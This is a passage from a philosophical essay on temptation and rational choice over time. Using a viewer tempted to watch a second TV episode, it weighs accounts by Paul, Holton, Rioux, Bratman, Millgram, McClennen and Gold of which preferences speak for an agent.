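|---|---|---|---|---|
| O0, no episodes | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
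| O1, one episode | 10 | 4 | 14 | 26 |
| O2, two episodes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 30 |

Equal weights produce her ranking at t1 and t3, and the fourfold weight produces her ranking at t2, but other weights would produce the same rankings. If w is the weight on fun, the totals are 10 for O0, 10 + 4w for O1 and 2 + 7w for O2. O2 beats O1 when w is more than 8/3 (about 2.67), and it comes last when w is less than 8/7 (about 1.14). We can therefore infer from her rankings only that she gives fun a weight below 1.14 at t1 and above 2.67 at t2.

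The totals are 10, 26 and 30 under either of two explanations. She may care about fun as much as before, and the next episode may attract her more only because it is about to start. Or she may, for the moment, care more about fun.

The fourfold weight's departure from equal weights doesn't show that it is inflated, because what counts as equal weighting depends on the units we chose for fun. We can multiply all the fun scores by four, to 0, 16 and 28, without changing anything about the viewer. Equal weights then give her ranking at t2, while her ranking at t1 requires her to count fun at a quarter of its score, so the stable preference now looks like the distorted one.

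She might also have kept the weights equal but overestimated how much fun O2 would be. On the original scale, O2 ranks highest if she expects more than 12 points of fun from it instead of 7. That prediction would be false, and by t3 she would know it. A mistaken weight is harder to detect, because she could predict everything about the afternoon correctly and still have the wrong weight.

### Which preference speaks for the agent

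Thoma credits Sarah Paul's *Doxastic Self-Control* (2015) with the idea that the longer-term preferences a person holds before and after temptation have a better claim to "speak for the agent", even while she is tempted. Paul's article *The courage of conviction*, also from 2015, describes how to recognise a preference that does not speak for the agent. Its example is someone who would ordinarily much rather get a good night's sleep than stay up watching the comedy *Broad City*. The temptation to watch one more episode makes the episode temporarily seem more valuable than it is. Paul says we can tell this from a genuine change of mind by its timing, since the person holds the opposite preference both before and after. Such distortions also tend to arise when the opportunity is easy to take, and to end in regret.

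The viewer's case has all these marks. But Paul's article is mainly about belief, and its central example is a philosopher who has weighed the arguments and concluded that View X is correct. When she arrives at a conference to present it, she loses confidence in it, although she has learned of no flaw in her reasoning. She starts to find the arguments of people at prestigious universities more convincing, though she previously held that prestige is no evidence at all. Paul argues that she may rationally keep her belief in X by treating her earlier assessment as her own best judgement, rather than the way things seem to her now.

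Paul thinks a person's own point of view can include her past assessments as well as her present one. If it included only the present, the philosopher would have to treat her earlier conclusion like another person's testimony and weigh it using the same judgement that her nerves have disturbed. A person still has to decide now which assessment to rely on, but it doesn't follow that she must choose her present one.

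This is harder to apply to the viewer. Whether View X is correct does not depend on when the philosopher thinks about it, so she is wrong at one of the two times. But there is no comparable fact about whether O1 is better than O2 for the viewer, unless her underlying concerns supply one and stay the same. Paul also says that when the evidence does not settle which assessment is corrupted, the thinker can decide which one to rely on, and Paul defends holding firm as permissible. This is weaker than the claim that a lasting preference speaks for a person because it lasts. If the viewer could choose at t2 which ranking speaks for her, she might choose the one she has then.

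A preference can be real and still be mistaken. Townsend, in *Staying true with the help of others*, adapts an example of a student who learns why a run of reds at roulette does not make black more likely. At the casino, she becomes convinced that black is almost certain to come up. Later that evening, after losing her savings, she sees the fallacy again. Townsend insists that she really did change her mind briefly at the table. Similarly, the viewer may really prefer O2 at t2 and still be wrong about which outcome best serves what she cares about.

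### What caused the change

One way to test the preference at t2 is to ask what produced it. Levy (2011), in *Resisting 'Weakness of the Will'*, holds that a lasting change of mind typically results from deliberation, while a weak-willed shift in judgement is brief, is usually regretted, and comes from tiring out one's self-control, which psychologists call "ego depletion". Levy cites an experiment by Wheeler and colleagues, who presented people with arguments against their existing views. Strong arguments persuaded depleted and rested people equally, but weak ones persuaded the depleted people more. Levy infers that depleted people are less able to reject the arguments that a temptation brings to mind.

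We would have good reason to distrust the viewer's new ranking if it depended on an excuse she would normally see through, such as the idea that a longer rest will let her finish the work in half the time. However, the experimental support is weaker than it looked in 2011, because large replication projects have since found little or no ego depletion. Thoma also doesn't say that the viewer is tired. She has just watched an episode, which might have clouded her judgement or only reminded her how much she likes the show.

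Research on children gives more direct evidence of how people's valuations change during temptation. In *Why not wait?*, Karniol and Miller (1983) ran three studies with 158 third-graders, who are usually eight or nine years old. The children could have a less preferred reward immediately or wait for one they liked better. In the first study, the preferred reward was physically present, and after ten minutes the children valued it less than they had at the start. In the second study, this happened only when they had initially valued the two rewards almost equally. The third study varied how similar and how noticeable the rewards were and measured how long the children waited. They gave up soonest in the conditions that had produced the most devaluation.

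These results suggest that a tempting option can win because the alternative comes to seem worse. In the television example, dividing the work scores by four instead of multiplying the fun scores gives totals of 2.5, 6.5 and 7.5, which produce the same ranking at t2. A viewer might therefore give in because finishing her work has come to seem less important, even if she finds the show no more attractive than usual.

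Richard Holton, who introduced the idea of a judgement shift, relies on this research. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, he concludes that thinking about the benefits of holding out can make people more likely to give in, because temptation leads them to value those benefits less. He adds that when the reward for waiting is much larger than the reward for giving in, thinking about it seems to strengthen their resolve. In his later book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, which Liberman quotes, he goes further, claiming that "as a matter of empirical fact, temptation normally induces judgment shift".

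Joshua May (2009), reviewing Holton's book for *Metapsychology*, objects that the experiments do not show this much. Karniol and Miller found that children valued the preferred reward less, but did not find that they came to rank it below the other one. Holton says a full shift will typically have happened by the time someone gives in, but May replies that this does not follow from the findings and would need separate experiments.

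Even if the children's rankings did flip, the new rankings were not necessarily wrong. Devaluation occurred only when the rewards were already close in value. A child who barely prefers one sweet to another has little reason to wait ten minutes for it, and loses little by giving up. The shift therefore appeared where it is hardest to show that giving in misrepresents what the child cares about. The viewer's choice is different if the unfinished work matters a great deal to her.

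Giving up can also be a sensible response to waiting. *Rational Temporal Predictions Can Underlie Apparent Failures to Delay Gratification* points out that when people do not know how long a delay will last, a long wait so far can be a reason to expect an even longer wait ahead. After forty minutes at a bus stop, for example, a person may start to suspect that the bus isn't coming. The paper reports that people's predictions do lengthen in this way in several everyday settings. In such situations, the best strategy is to wait for a limited time and then leave. This could explain why a child stops waiting, though it is less clear why it would make the sweet seem less valuable. It does not explain the viewer's case, because she knows how long an episode lasts and when she needs to start work.

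### Fit with the rest of what she wants

The viewer's other attitudes may show whether she has come to care more about fun. Gauthier's "vanishing point" preferences, which concern similar choices further in the future, can help show this, though they did not supply the strategy he wanted. Suppose that at t2 the viewer wants a second episode today but still wants to watch only one tomorrow. If she now gave fun in general four times its former weight, we would expect her to want two episodes tomorrow as well. Likewise, if she turned down a colleague's invitation to play table tennis for an hour because of her work, it would be odd to say that fun in general had become so important to her. It would seem more likely that this one episode had affected her in a way that her wider concerns did not explain.

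She might answer that she simply cares more about enjoying herself this afternoon than about enjoying herself tomorrow. This may be unusual, but it is not instrumentally irrational.

Temptation may also change the attitudes we would use to test a momentary preference. Levy describes a study in which Wang and colleagues asked people to choose films to watch on a later day, and depleted people chose fewer highbrow films than the others did. The doubts about ego depletion apply to this study too. But if the viewer's wishes for tomorrow shifted along with her wishes for today, her ranking at t2 would fit well with everything else she wanted then, and all of these wishes could still revert an hour later. A good fit is therefore weaker evidence for the momentary preference than a poor fit is against it.

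### Her view on reflection

At t3 the viewer wishes she had stopped. Her regret is some evidence that the second episode did not serve her concerns, but her old ranking has returned, so she is bound to judge the afternoon less favourably than she did at t2. Her regret would be stronger evidence if she could identify what went wrong. She might admit, for example, that at t2 she told herself she could finish the work in twenty minutes when she knew it would take two hours. If she can say only that she now cares more about the work, she may just have cared less about it at t2.

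Asking her to reflect at t2 has a different drawback. If she thinks carefully about the work she won't finish and still ranks O2 first, this should count in favour of O2. But Paul warns that this kind of distortion affects how the reasons themselves appear, so reviewing them can repeat the mistake. The philosopher in Paul's example reopens the question at the conference and talks herself out of a belief that her evidence supported.

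Perhaps the disagreement itself should trouble the viewer. *Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021), the abstract of a talk, suggests that disagreement with one's resolute self might be a "defeater" for a tempted judgement, meaning that it removes the judgement's justification. At t2 the viewer knows that she ranked the options differently an hour ago with the same information. But she could equally have noticed at t1 that she was about to disagree with herself. The agreement between her rankings at t1 and t3 adds little, because they are not independent. If she always worries too much about work when she isn't watching television, she will make the same mistake before and after. The disagreement supports the stable ranking only if she has some reason to think that she judges less well when tempted.

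### Acting against one's present judgement

If temptation has changed the viewer's judgement as well as her preference, stopping is akratic. Sun and others think akrasia can be rational, because a person may respond to a good reason that her judgement overlooks.

The standard example comes from Mark Twain's novel *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck believes he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but cannot bring himself to do it. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly calls cases like this "inverse akrasia". Huck acts against his judgement, but he is moved by real reasons not to betray Jim, even though he doesn't recognise them as reasons.

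Rioux (2022), in *A Higher-Order Approach to Diachronic Continence*, compares Huck with Liam, who is going to a friend's wedding two days before he runs a marathon. Liam has resolved not to drink, but he knows that at the wedding he will decide that he should, and that he will regret it afterwards. If he wrongly discounts the race while there, but his concern for it still keeps him from drinking, he is like Huck. The viewer would be too if she judged that the second episode was worth it but switched off because she still cared about her work. She would not be like Huck if she stopped only because her internet connection failed, since she would then get O1 without responding to any reason for it.

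Rioux thinks this explanation covers some cases of temptation but not all. At the wedding, Liam may discover how good it would be to celebrate with his friends. His new judgement could then be a proper response to everything he knows, so that abstaining would not respond to any reason he is neglecting. Because he has learned something relevant, this is not a case of temptation in the strict sense, but Rioux thinks Liam should still keep his resolution.

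Rioux argues from the case of Julia, who works out that she owes a friend $60. Julia knows that she has taken a drug that very probably impairs her arithmetic, and that she would not notice if it had. The drug has not affected her and her answer is right, but Rioux thinks it would still be irrational for Julia to trust her calculation as if she had never taken the drug. Similarly, Liam knows that committed runners at social events before a race often misjudge how much they should drink, so he has evidence that his judgement is unreliable, whether or not it is wrong on this occasion.

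Rioux explains this by saying that a person has a fact as a reason only if she knows it and can reliably recognise what it supports. Someone with no mathematical training who knows the premises of a difficult proof is not at fault for failing to draw its conclusion. Rioux argues that Liam is in a comparable position with the new considerations in favour of drinking, because he has evidence that he is unreliable. If he relied on them anyway, he would be following a policy that leads people astray whenever their judgement really is impaired. He can use only the reasons he considered before the wedding, and they support abstaining. Ideally, he would also give up the judgement that he should drink. If he keeps it but acts against it, Rioux thinks he is less than fully rational, but more rational than if he gave in.

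This answer to the viewer's problem is attractive because she can use it without knowing whether her ranking at t2 is mistaken, as long as she has good evidence that rankings she forms just after an episode tend to be. Paul is more cautious about such evidence. She points out that strong emotions, unlike drugs and sleepless nights, are an inescapable part of life, and that we can't be required to stop trusting ourselves whenever we feel one. Rioux could reply that Liam's evidence concerns a particular kind of occasion on which people like him often go wrong. The viewer might have similar evidence if she had spent many previous afternoons convincing herself that one more episode would do no harm.

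Rioux's argument needs a standard for what counts as going wrong. Julia's case has one, since arithmetic determines what she owes. But the other runners' regret shows that they misjudged the situation only if they cared just as much about the race during the party. If they cared less about it then, they were not unreliable, and their record gives Liam no reason to doubt himself. The argument therefore requires the concerns behind the changing preferences to have stayed the same, unless some standard independent of those concerns shows that the runners were wrong.

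### When the concerns themselves change

The viewer's concern for fun may really rise at t2 and fall again by t3. If so, as Thoma accepts, watching the second episode is not an instrumental mistake, and instrumental rationality does not require the viewer's concerns to be stable.

Thoma sees two ways to argue more generally for resisting temptation. One is to argue that people ordinarily have desires that support resisting it in a wide range of situations. This is plausible, since most people who plan to finish their work, stay healthy or save money still care about these things when something more enjoyable comes along. But this is a claim about what people are usually like, and a viewer may be an exception on a particular afternoon. Thoma allows for such exceptions, as in the case of the woman who asks for an epidural during labour.

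The other way is to count a case as temptation only if the person's underlying desires favour resisting throughout. Resisting would then always be instrumentally rational, and the only difficulty would be finding the motivation to do it. This definition makes the theory tidier, but it doesn't help the viewer decide whether to press play. She would first have to find out whether she was being tempted, which depends on whether she still cares about her work as much as she did when the break began.

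## Stable preferences as the agent's standpoint over time

Sometimes a person's concerns really do change while a temptation lasts, and her preference at that moment is not a mistake. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that it can still be rational for her to do what she planned. On his view, her plans and policies help settle where she stands on a question, and they can override even a sincere preference.

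Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, describes someone who values both pleasant dinners and working afterwards. One glass of wine adds to the dinner. A second would be very nice but would spoil the evening's work, so in general she ranks one-glass dinners above two-glass dinners. But when the second glass is on offer during dinner, she briefly values two glasses more highly "just this once". She knows this will happen often. The question is whether she can rationally adopt a policy of having one glass, and then rationally keep to it when she is tempted.

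While she is tempted, this drinker still has her policy and thinks one-glass dinners are the better pattern. Thoma's viewer need not have any opinion about other afternoons. To apply Bratman's arguments to her, we can add that she has a policy of watching one episode per coffee break and that at t2 she wants to make an exception today.

Bratman agrees that instrumental rationality depends on a person's present attitudes. But these include her policies and commitments as well as her ranking of the options in front of her. Drinking the second glass is rational relative to the ranking, and refusing it is rational relative to the policy. Philosophers usually assume that the ranking determines what is rational on balance, and Bratman asks why it should. His view is a good answer to the complaint about the dead hand of the past, because a policy the viewer still has at t2 is as much a present attitude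 as her desire for another episode. It is less helpful if she drops the policy as soon as the first episode ends.

### How a policy could speak for a person

Bratman thinks that a person's ranking normally decides the matter because it expresses where she stands. He calls this agential authority, and many attitudes lack it. A person can feel a flash of spite towards a friend, for example, without that settling where she stands on the friendship. Bratman wants to explain the difference without imagining an inner self who chooses among her attitudes, so he looks at what the attitudes do.

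Bratman starts from a view of personal identity that goes back to John Locke, on which psychological connections make someone the same person over time. Locke had memory in mind, but intentions can also provide such connections. If a woman decides on Monday to visit her brother and goes on Friday because of that decision, the intention connects who she is on Monday with who she is on Friday. It also organises her planning in between, since she won't arrange anything else for Friday. Bratman proposes that attitudes which organise a person's thought and action in this way have an important claim to speak for that person.

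He then applies this idea to valuing. In his sense, to value something is, in the basic case, to have a policy of treating it as a justifying consideration when deciding what to do. Someone who values punctuality, for instance, regularly counts it as a reason against taking a train that the train will arrive late. Valuing something is more than judging it good, because people recognise many goods that play no part in their decisions. A man may think opera is good but never consider it when planning an evening. Since policies of this kind shape a person's reasoning over months and years, valuing normally has agential authority. That would explain why it is normally rational for people to do what they value most.

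The explanation does not apply to the second glass of wine, because valuing two glasses just this once is not a general policy. Bratman describes it as an intention about present reasoning only, a commitment to give the second glass more weight now. The drinker's one-glass policy has the stronger claim to speak for her because it structures her dinners and evenings for as long as she keeps it, while this intention structures only a few minutes of her life. It may therefore be rational on balance to refuse the second glass.

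The viewer's one-episode policy similarly lets her start the show without worrying about the afternoon and plan her work for after the break. Her wish to make an exception does nothing comparable. But the argument is weaker if she has no general policy and only decided at t1 what to do today. That decision organises perhaps an hour and a half, and the wish to keep watching organises the second half of that time. The decision still organises more than the wish does, but it is hard to believe that this difference could settle which of them speaks for her.

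### Holding a person together

Even if a policy helps make an agent one person over time, it may not speak for her. Millgram (2013), in *Segmented Agency*, calls the step from the first claim to the second Bratman's "Master Move" and complains that Bratman never properly argues for it. Many things hold something together without speaking for it. A cover holds a book together, but the blurb may misdescribe the contents. A police force may hold a state together, but the state's official spokesman speaks for it.

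Millgram also offers a direct counterexample. He imagines spending summer afternoons, year after year, working out how he would give away a fortune he is sure he will never have. One of his rules is to favour any institution that offers to name something embarrassing after him. The rule is stable and conflicts with none of his other policies, and he would probably follow it out of inertia if he ever got the money. But it is only a daydream and does not speak for him. Bratman could reply that the rule has never organised any action, whereas the drinker acts on her policy most evenings. That seems fair, but it does not explain why organising action should confer authority.

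The viewer might ask the same question at t2. She could agree that her policy shapes her afternoons but answer that today she cares more about the show than about the shape of her afternoon. A second episode wouldn't threaten her identity either, because her memories, her friendships and hundreds of other plans would still connect her to the person who began the break. Bratman can reply that only the comparison matters, and that her wish to continue connects her to other times even less than the policy does. But such a small advantage seems a poor reason to override something she now cares about a great deal.

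Bratman adds that a policy speaks for a person only if she is satisfied with it, which means roughly that it does not conflict with her other policies about how to reason. Millgram doubts that many policies pass this test. Children pick up policies from their parents, from television and from one another, and there is no reason to expect all these policies to agree. The viewer may have learned from one parent to put work first and from the other never to let work spoil a break. In that case a policy supports each of her rankings, and Bratman's account does not determine which one speaks for her. Millgram argues that we can't say she should sort the conflict out for herself, because we would first need to know which attitudes count as her own.

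His wider complaint is that philosophers have idealised unity. People adapt very closely to one way of life and then, sometimes without warning, have to adapt to another. He describes a Jewish philosophy professor in 1930s Germany whose policies include taking his old supervisor's advice, ignoring outlandish rumours and keeping politics out of career decisions. These policies may have served him well for years, but following them now could get him killed. The professor is not facing a temptation, since the world has changed and he has no reason to expect his old outlook to return. Still, dropping a policy that once organised his life could express what he values better than keeping it would. If so, the authority of a policy must depend on something besides how much of a life it has organised.

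### Regret at plan's end

Bratman's other argument appeals to how the person will later look back on her choice. An early version appears in his 1998 paper *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, which addresses a conflict between two plausible principles. One is that a person can rationally plan to do something only if it will be rational for her to do it when the time comes. The other is that what is rational for her at that time depends on how she then ranks her options. Together they imply that if the viewer foresees ranking O2 first at t2, she can't even rationally plan at t1 to stop after one episode.

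Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) compare several responses. A sophisticated agent accepts both principles. A strongly resolute agent rejects the second, but according to the notes, this makes too little of her agency when she acts, as if she were a machine locked into its plan. Bratman instead adds a no-regret condition, which requires that at plan's end the person will be glad if she has stuck with her resolution and regretful if she has abandoned it. In the 1998 paper's example, Ann wants to be able to read after dinner, but her preference changes during the meal. According to *Resolution and Resolve*, Ann does not experience the new preference as compulsive, so we can't dismiss it on that ground.

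One advantage of the no-regret condition is that it does not support every plan. In a puzzle from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, someone can win a large reward by deciding now to drink a disgusting toxin later. The reward depends only on the decision and arrives before she is due to drink. Once she has the money, drinking would only make her ill, and she would regret it. The condition therefore does not support drinking, although it does support the viewer in stopping after one episode. A simple rule of sticking to one's plans would support both.

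In the 2005 essay, Bratman explains how regret bears on the policy. People have limited time and attention, and they need to coordinate with others and with themselves, so they benefit from fairly stable plans. He thinks this supports a presumption in favour of a prior plan, provided that the person doesn't distrust the way she formed it. The presumption puts the burden of proof on considerations against the plan, rather than adding a further reason to weigh against them. Normally, a present ranking that puts some alternative strictly higher is enough to meet that burden, and insisting on the plan anyway would be policy worship. But if the person knows that she would regret acting on this ranking, and would be glad to have held firm, Bratman thinks the ranking can fail to defeat the presumption.

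Bratman says that regret matters because people who plan normally identify with how they will see things later. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, notes that Bratman first emphasised the practical need for stable intentions and later based the no-regret condition on agential authority. Bratman's *Temptation and the Agent's Standpoint* (2014) takes the later approach, appealing to the significance that future regret has for the agent's present standpoint. So the viewer's regret at t3 is supposed to count at t2 because of something true of her at t2.

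By t3, however, her old ranking has returned, so her regret can't provide an independent check on it. Almost any temptation case will satisfy the no-regret condition, because the return of the original ranking is part of what makes it a temptation case.

The no-regret condition does not give us any reason to think that the ranking an agent returns to is the better one. Suppose we reverse the example, so that before and after her breaks the viewer prefers watching two episodes, but she always briefly wants to work when the first one ends. If she planned to watch two, she would regret going back to work early and be glad to have stayed, so the condition now supports watching the second episode. Bratman could accept this result, because a theory of where someone stands should not favor work over fun.

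The result also depends on when she looks back. Halfway through the second episode she may be delighted with her decision, at t3 she regrets it, and years later she might wish she had been less strict with herself. Bratman fixes the time by tying regret to the end of the plan. In later work he explains that the project of resisting a temptation includes one's later reflections on whether one resisted. That is plausible for someone trying to give up drinking, but less obvious for a plan to watch one episode.

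Thoma points out that a present ranking already reflects any concern about future regret. So if the viewer's ranking at t2 takes in everything she cares about at that moment, Bratman counts her regret twice. To avoid this, he needs the ranking to be a narrower evaluation of the two options, one that can conflict with her standpoint as a whole. This fits a viewer who is so absorbed by a cliffhanger that she gives little thought to an afternoon she does care about, but not one who has thought about the regret and concluded that the episode is worth it.

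Hinchman suggests that a more specific kind of regret explains why intentions are stable. When someone forms an intention, she expects that, until the plan is complete, she will continue to see acting on it as acting on something that spoke for her. She aims to avoid having to ask, "How could I have trusted that intention?" Hinchman calls this trust-regret. A viewer might be sorry about her unfinished work without feeling trust-regret, if she still thought it had been reasonable to trust her decision to keep watching. Trust-regret is therefore more informative than disappointment with how the afternoon went. But she would still be judging her decision after her old ranking had returned, and that return may be what makes the decision look untrustworthy.

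### Governing oneself over time

*A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (Bratman 2017), written for Bratman's 2018 book, considers someone who resolves in the morning to have only one drink at a party. She knows that at the party she will think it better to drink more, and that she will regret it if she does. If she keeps her resolution, she acts against her evaluation at the time, which looks like a failure to govern herself, even though willpower is supposed to be one of the clearest examples of self-government. But drinking more would break with her plan, which looks like a failure to govern herself over time.

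Bratman holds that a person governs herself over time only if she also governs herself at each point along the way. Ulysses does not qualify because, although he manages himself successfully, the ropes prevent him from governing himself while the Sirens sing. Self-governance over time also requires connections between a person's choices at different times, which Bratman models on the connections between people who act together. When two people carry out a joint project, each intends that they do it partly through the other's intention, and they fit their detailed plans together. Bratman says that a viewer who carries out her own plan similarly acts "together" with herself. At t1 she intends to stop by way of the intention she will have at t2, and at t2 she stops as a way of following through on what she intended at t1. She can't influence her earlier self, so Bratman compares her to the later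 generations who work on a cathedral.

His account works best where a person's values leave the choice open. He borrows an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a young man must either stay with his mother or leave to fight with the Free French. The young man thinks the conflicting values cannot be compared. He decides to stay, and later, having learned nothing new, decides to go. Either choice would express something he values, so he may be governing himself each time. But switching breaks the connection between his earlier plan and his later action, and to that extent weakens his self-government over time. The same would be true of a viewer whose concerns did not settle whether a second episode was worth leaving work unfinished.

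Temptation is harder because the viewer does favour one option at t2. Bratman considers saying that her resolution simply outranks her present evaluation in settling where she stands. He now thinks this would be hard to defend if we had only the resolution and the evaluation to go on. In a note, he says that his earlier efforts in this direction, made in a longer paper that the 2005 essay mostly condenses, do not apply generally enough. He has therefore stepped back from the argument that the one-glass policy has more authority than the wish for a second glass.

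He also doesn't think it is enough for the viewer to bring her ranking at t2 into line with her rankings at t1 and t3. At t2 she will think that those rankings are the mistaken ones, and it's unclear why she should care about agreeing with herself for its own sake. Philosophers call that a concern with mere "tidiness".

Bratman's solution is that people who govern themselves over time also aim to do so, perhaps without ever having put it into words. He argues that this end, unlike tidiness, is plausibly worth wanting. It supports keeping a plan only if the person's standpoint at that moment, with the end's help, would favour keeping it.

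Suppose that, apart from her end of governing herself over time, what the viewer cares about at t2 gives the second episode 7 points and stopping 5. If that end would add 3 points to stopping, stopping scores 8 against 7, and she can stop while governing herself both at t2 and over the whole afternoon. If the end would add only 1 point, stopping would score 6 against 7 and still go against her standpoint at t2. It would not be an act of self-government, so the end does not support it. Bratman accepts that this will sometimes happen.

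In this account, later regret still explains why the end does not recommend drinking Kavka's toxin. Someone who drank it would be following her earlier plan but not acting together with the later self who regretted it.

When stopping wins by 8 to 7, however, the viewer is no longer acting against her evaluation. Bratman accepts this, saying that once her standpoint has shifted, she can change her evaluation back in favour of stopping. The earlier doubt about resolute choice then returns, because she is doing what she now prefers. Her stable preference prevails because, at t2, she has another end that favours the same option. A time-slice theorist such as Hedden could agree that this viewer should stop, since everything that makes stopping rational is in her mind at t2. If she lacks the end, or has it only weakly, she has no reason, on this argument, to switch off.

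Giving weight to earlier plans may also seem to let a person create reasons merely by planning. In replies to critics, also titled *Planning, time, and self-governance*, Bratman answers Sergio Tenenbaum by denying that his own account leads to any unacceptable bootstrapping of this kind. Nefsky and Tenenbaum raise a related puzzle in *Extended Agency and the Problem of Diachronic Autonomy*. Someone decides at breakfast to have a burrito at noon, and at noon she buys one. If she is simply abiding by the morning's decision, her earlier self seems to be in control. Bratman can answer that if self-governance is one of her ends, she cares at noon about following through.

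### Exceptions

The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou questions whether the main example in Bratman's 2018 book clearly involves giving in to temptation. As Thoma's reply to Gauthier showed, a person can favour a pattern and still favour an exception to it today. If the drinker thinks it would be best to stick to one glass at dinner in general but make an exception tonight, and she takes the second glass, it isn't clear that she has given in to temptation. Andreou argues that if we interpret the example differently, it does not raise quite the challenges Bratman describes, and his solution does not directly address the ones it does raise.

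Bratman replies that a general assessment in favour of a pattern is common and important but need not be fundamental to willpower. On his later account, the person's earlier resolution can play that role instead. This account is easier to apply to Thoma's viewer, who may have resolved to watch one episode today without having a view about coffee breaks in general. It also means that Bratman can't rely on her general assessment to show that watching the second episode is a mistake. If she is happy with a pattern that includes an exception today, he has to appeal to her resolution and her wish to govern herself over time.

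### Whether people want to govern themselves

Bratman infers that people have self-governance as an end, since this would best explain how planning works in their lives. Millgram, in a review of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, finds this hard to believe. The popularity of romance novels and thrillers suggests that many people long to be swept away by uncontrollable passions or urgent events. People have children and take jobs with capricious employers, although both make it harder to plan their lives. They use mobile phones to rearrange appointments from one minute to the next. Millgram concludes that self-governance is at most a low priority for them, well below convenience.

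None of this evidence is decisive. Someone can enjoy stories about losing control without wanting to lose it, as Millgram recognises when he distinguishes fantasies from desires. Having a child can also be part of a plan for one's life, even if it disrupts many smaller plans. But Millgram is right that the end would have to be fairly strong, because it must be able to outweigh a temptation. A viewer who enjoys being carried along by a cliffhanger may not care enough about directing her own afternoon.

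Bratman remarks that he is discussing only people who care about governing themselves. Millgram thinks this makes Bratman's explanation too narrow. A battalion commander who carries out other people's orders can also fail to follow through on a plan, and he seems to go wrong in the same way as someone who governs herself. An explanation that depends on wanting to govern oneself can't cover them both.

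Sarah Paul takes the more sceptical position that abandoning an intention under temptation is not irrational in itself. *Diachronic Incontinence Is a Problem in Moral Philosophy* (2014) is her article on "incontinence", her term for failing to maintain an intention that one should have maintained. Interviewed by Marshall in *How far do you have to go before it's a crime*, she says that distinguishing such failures from harmless changes of mind is a deep puzzle. Some philosophers have proposed that it is irrational to abandon an intention unless one judges that another action would be better, but a tempted person often does judge this. A viewer who sincerely thinks at t2 that the second episode is the better choice would satisfy the requirement.

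Paul tentatively holds that there is almost always good reason not to be incontinent "from the perspective of living well", but that it may be wrong to call incontinence irrational. Someone who intends to learn the piano and gives up whenever practice becomes dull may be rational each time and still miss much that would have been good for her. The same could be true of a viewer who loses an hour's work every afternoon. Criticizing the viewer on this ground requires an account of what is good for her that does not simply repeat one of her rankings. It does not require showing that her ranking at t1 speaks for her, or that she cares at t2 about governing her life.

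## Combining the preferences an agent holds at different times

We can judge the viewer without siding with any one of her rankings by asking which choice does best by her combined preferences at t1, t2 and t3. Philosophers who try this usually treat her time slices as members of a group and borrow from theories about how groups should decide.

### What every time slice prefers

Edward McClennen defends resolute choice using an idea from economics, the Pareto improvement, which is a change that leaves some people better off and nobody worse off. He applies this idea to the time slices of one person. As Thoma explains in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, McClennen thinks resolute choice has an advantage over sophisticated choice whenever it leaves at least one time slice better off and none worse off.

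The television example passes this test because the resolute viewer gets O1, the sophisticated viewer gets O0, and every slice ranks O1 above O0.

However, the test doesn't settle whether she should watch one episode or two. She ranks O1 above O2 at t1 and t3 but O2 above O1 at t2, so a switch in either direction would be worse by at least one of her rankings. McClennen still has to explain, then, why she should stop after the first episode. According to *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, he answers that the later self has an incentive to keep the earlier self's resolve when resolute choice is the best outcome for the selves together. But by her ranking at t2, she would do even better by watching the second episode.

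Perhaps she should stop because her time slices are cooperating. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, neither prisoner needs to care about the pair, but each does better if both follow a rule that makes cooperation possible. Thoma thinks this is the best way to understand McClennen's argument, but objects that the argument fails however we think of time slices.

Suppose first that an agent's time slices are separate agents who exist one after another. The slice at t2 then has to carry out a resolution she had no say in. Thoma compares her to a farmer who harvests half his field, takes a break, and comes back to find that his neighbour has harvested the rest. The neighbour did it only because he expected help in return, but the farmer never promised any. Helping might be nice, but if the farmer doesn't care about being nice, staying at home isn't instrumentally irrational.

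If the slices are stages of a single agent, the viewer at t2 made the resolution herself but has since changed her mind, and we normally assume that a person's new preferences override her old ones. She is like the neighbour who no longer wants the help he was promised. The analogy with cooperation works only if the slices are unified enough for the viewer at t2 to recognise the resolution as her own, but not so unified that her new preference cancels it. Thoma doesn't see how both conditions could plausibly hold. Bratman adds that the earlier slice is no longer around to cooperate with, but Thoma doesn't find this decisive, because a strategy like Gauthier's would have people keep assurances even to the dead.

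### Asking what the person over time should do

Natalie Gold tries to meet both conditions with team reasoning, a theory that others developed to explain cooperation between people. A prisoner who asks "What should I do?" will conclude that she should betray the other prisoner. If she asks "What should we do?", she can see that another pair of choices is better than mutual betrayal, and do her part in it. Gold (2013) applies this theory to time slices in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Self-Control*. At t2, the viewer's "we" refers to the person over time.

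Gold compares self-control to experiments in which people contribute to a shared pot. Suppose ten people can each put in £1, and the experimenter triples the total and divides it equally. Each pound returns only 30p to the person who gave it, but if everyone gives, everyone gets £3. A smoker's time slices can be in a similar position. Today's slice has to go without a cigarette, while later slices get most of the benefit. Today's slice would most like to smoke today and quit tomorrow, but tomorrow's slice will also want to smoke that day and quit the next.

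Gold argues that it is not always enough for each slice to care about the others. Passing an exam, for instance, may require a minimum number of evenings of study. A slice who cares equally about every other slice may still reasonably skip tonight if she expects the others not to study, since one evening alone would achieve nothing. A slice who reasons as a team member instead looks for a combination of evenings that would be enough to pass, and does her share.

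Gold replies to Thoma that we should distinguish how time slices relate to each other from how they relate to the person they belong to. She accepts that the preferences of the slice at t2 replace those of the slice at t1. But in her account of temptation, the person's overall judgement about what is best doesn't change during the afternoon. If the slice at t2 identifies with the person, it adopts that judgement as its own. Because the slice isn't keeping a bargain that an earlier slice forced on it, it doesn't matter that it never agreed to one.

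Resolutions also have a role in this account. Gold compares the viewer at t1 to a football coach who works out the plan and tells the players what to do. The viewer memorizes the best plan, and if at t2 she identifies with the person, she only has to remember her part. Remembering the plan may also make her more likely to identify with the person, by reminding her that she has interests beyond the next half hour.

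The viewer at t1 may not know whether this will happen. Gold therefore borrows a version of team reasoning in which a planner takes into account the probability that other members will do their part. To apply this to the earlier example, we can treat the scores at t1, which were 10 for no episodes, 14 for one and 9 for two, as the person's own. If p is the probability that she will stop at t2, starting the show has an expected score of 14p + 9(1 − p). She should start if p is above 0.2, because the expected score is then more than the 10 for watching no episodes.

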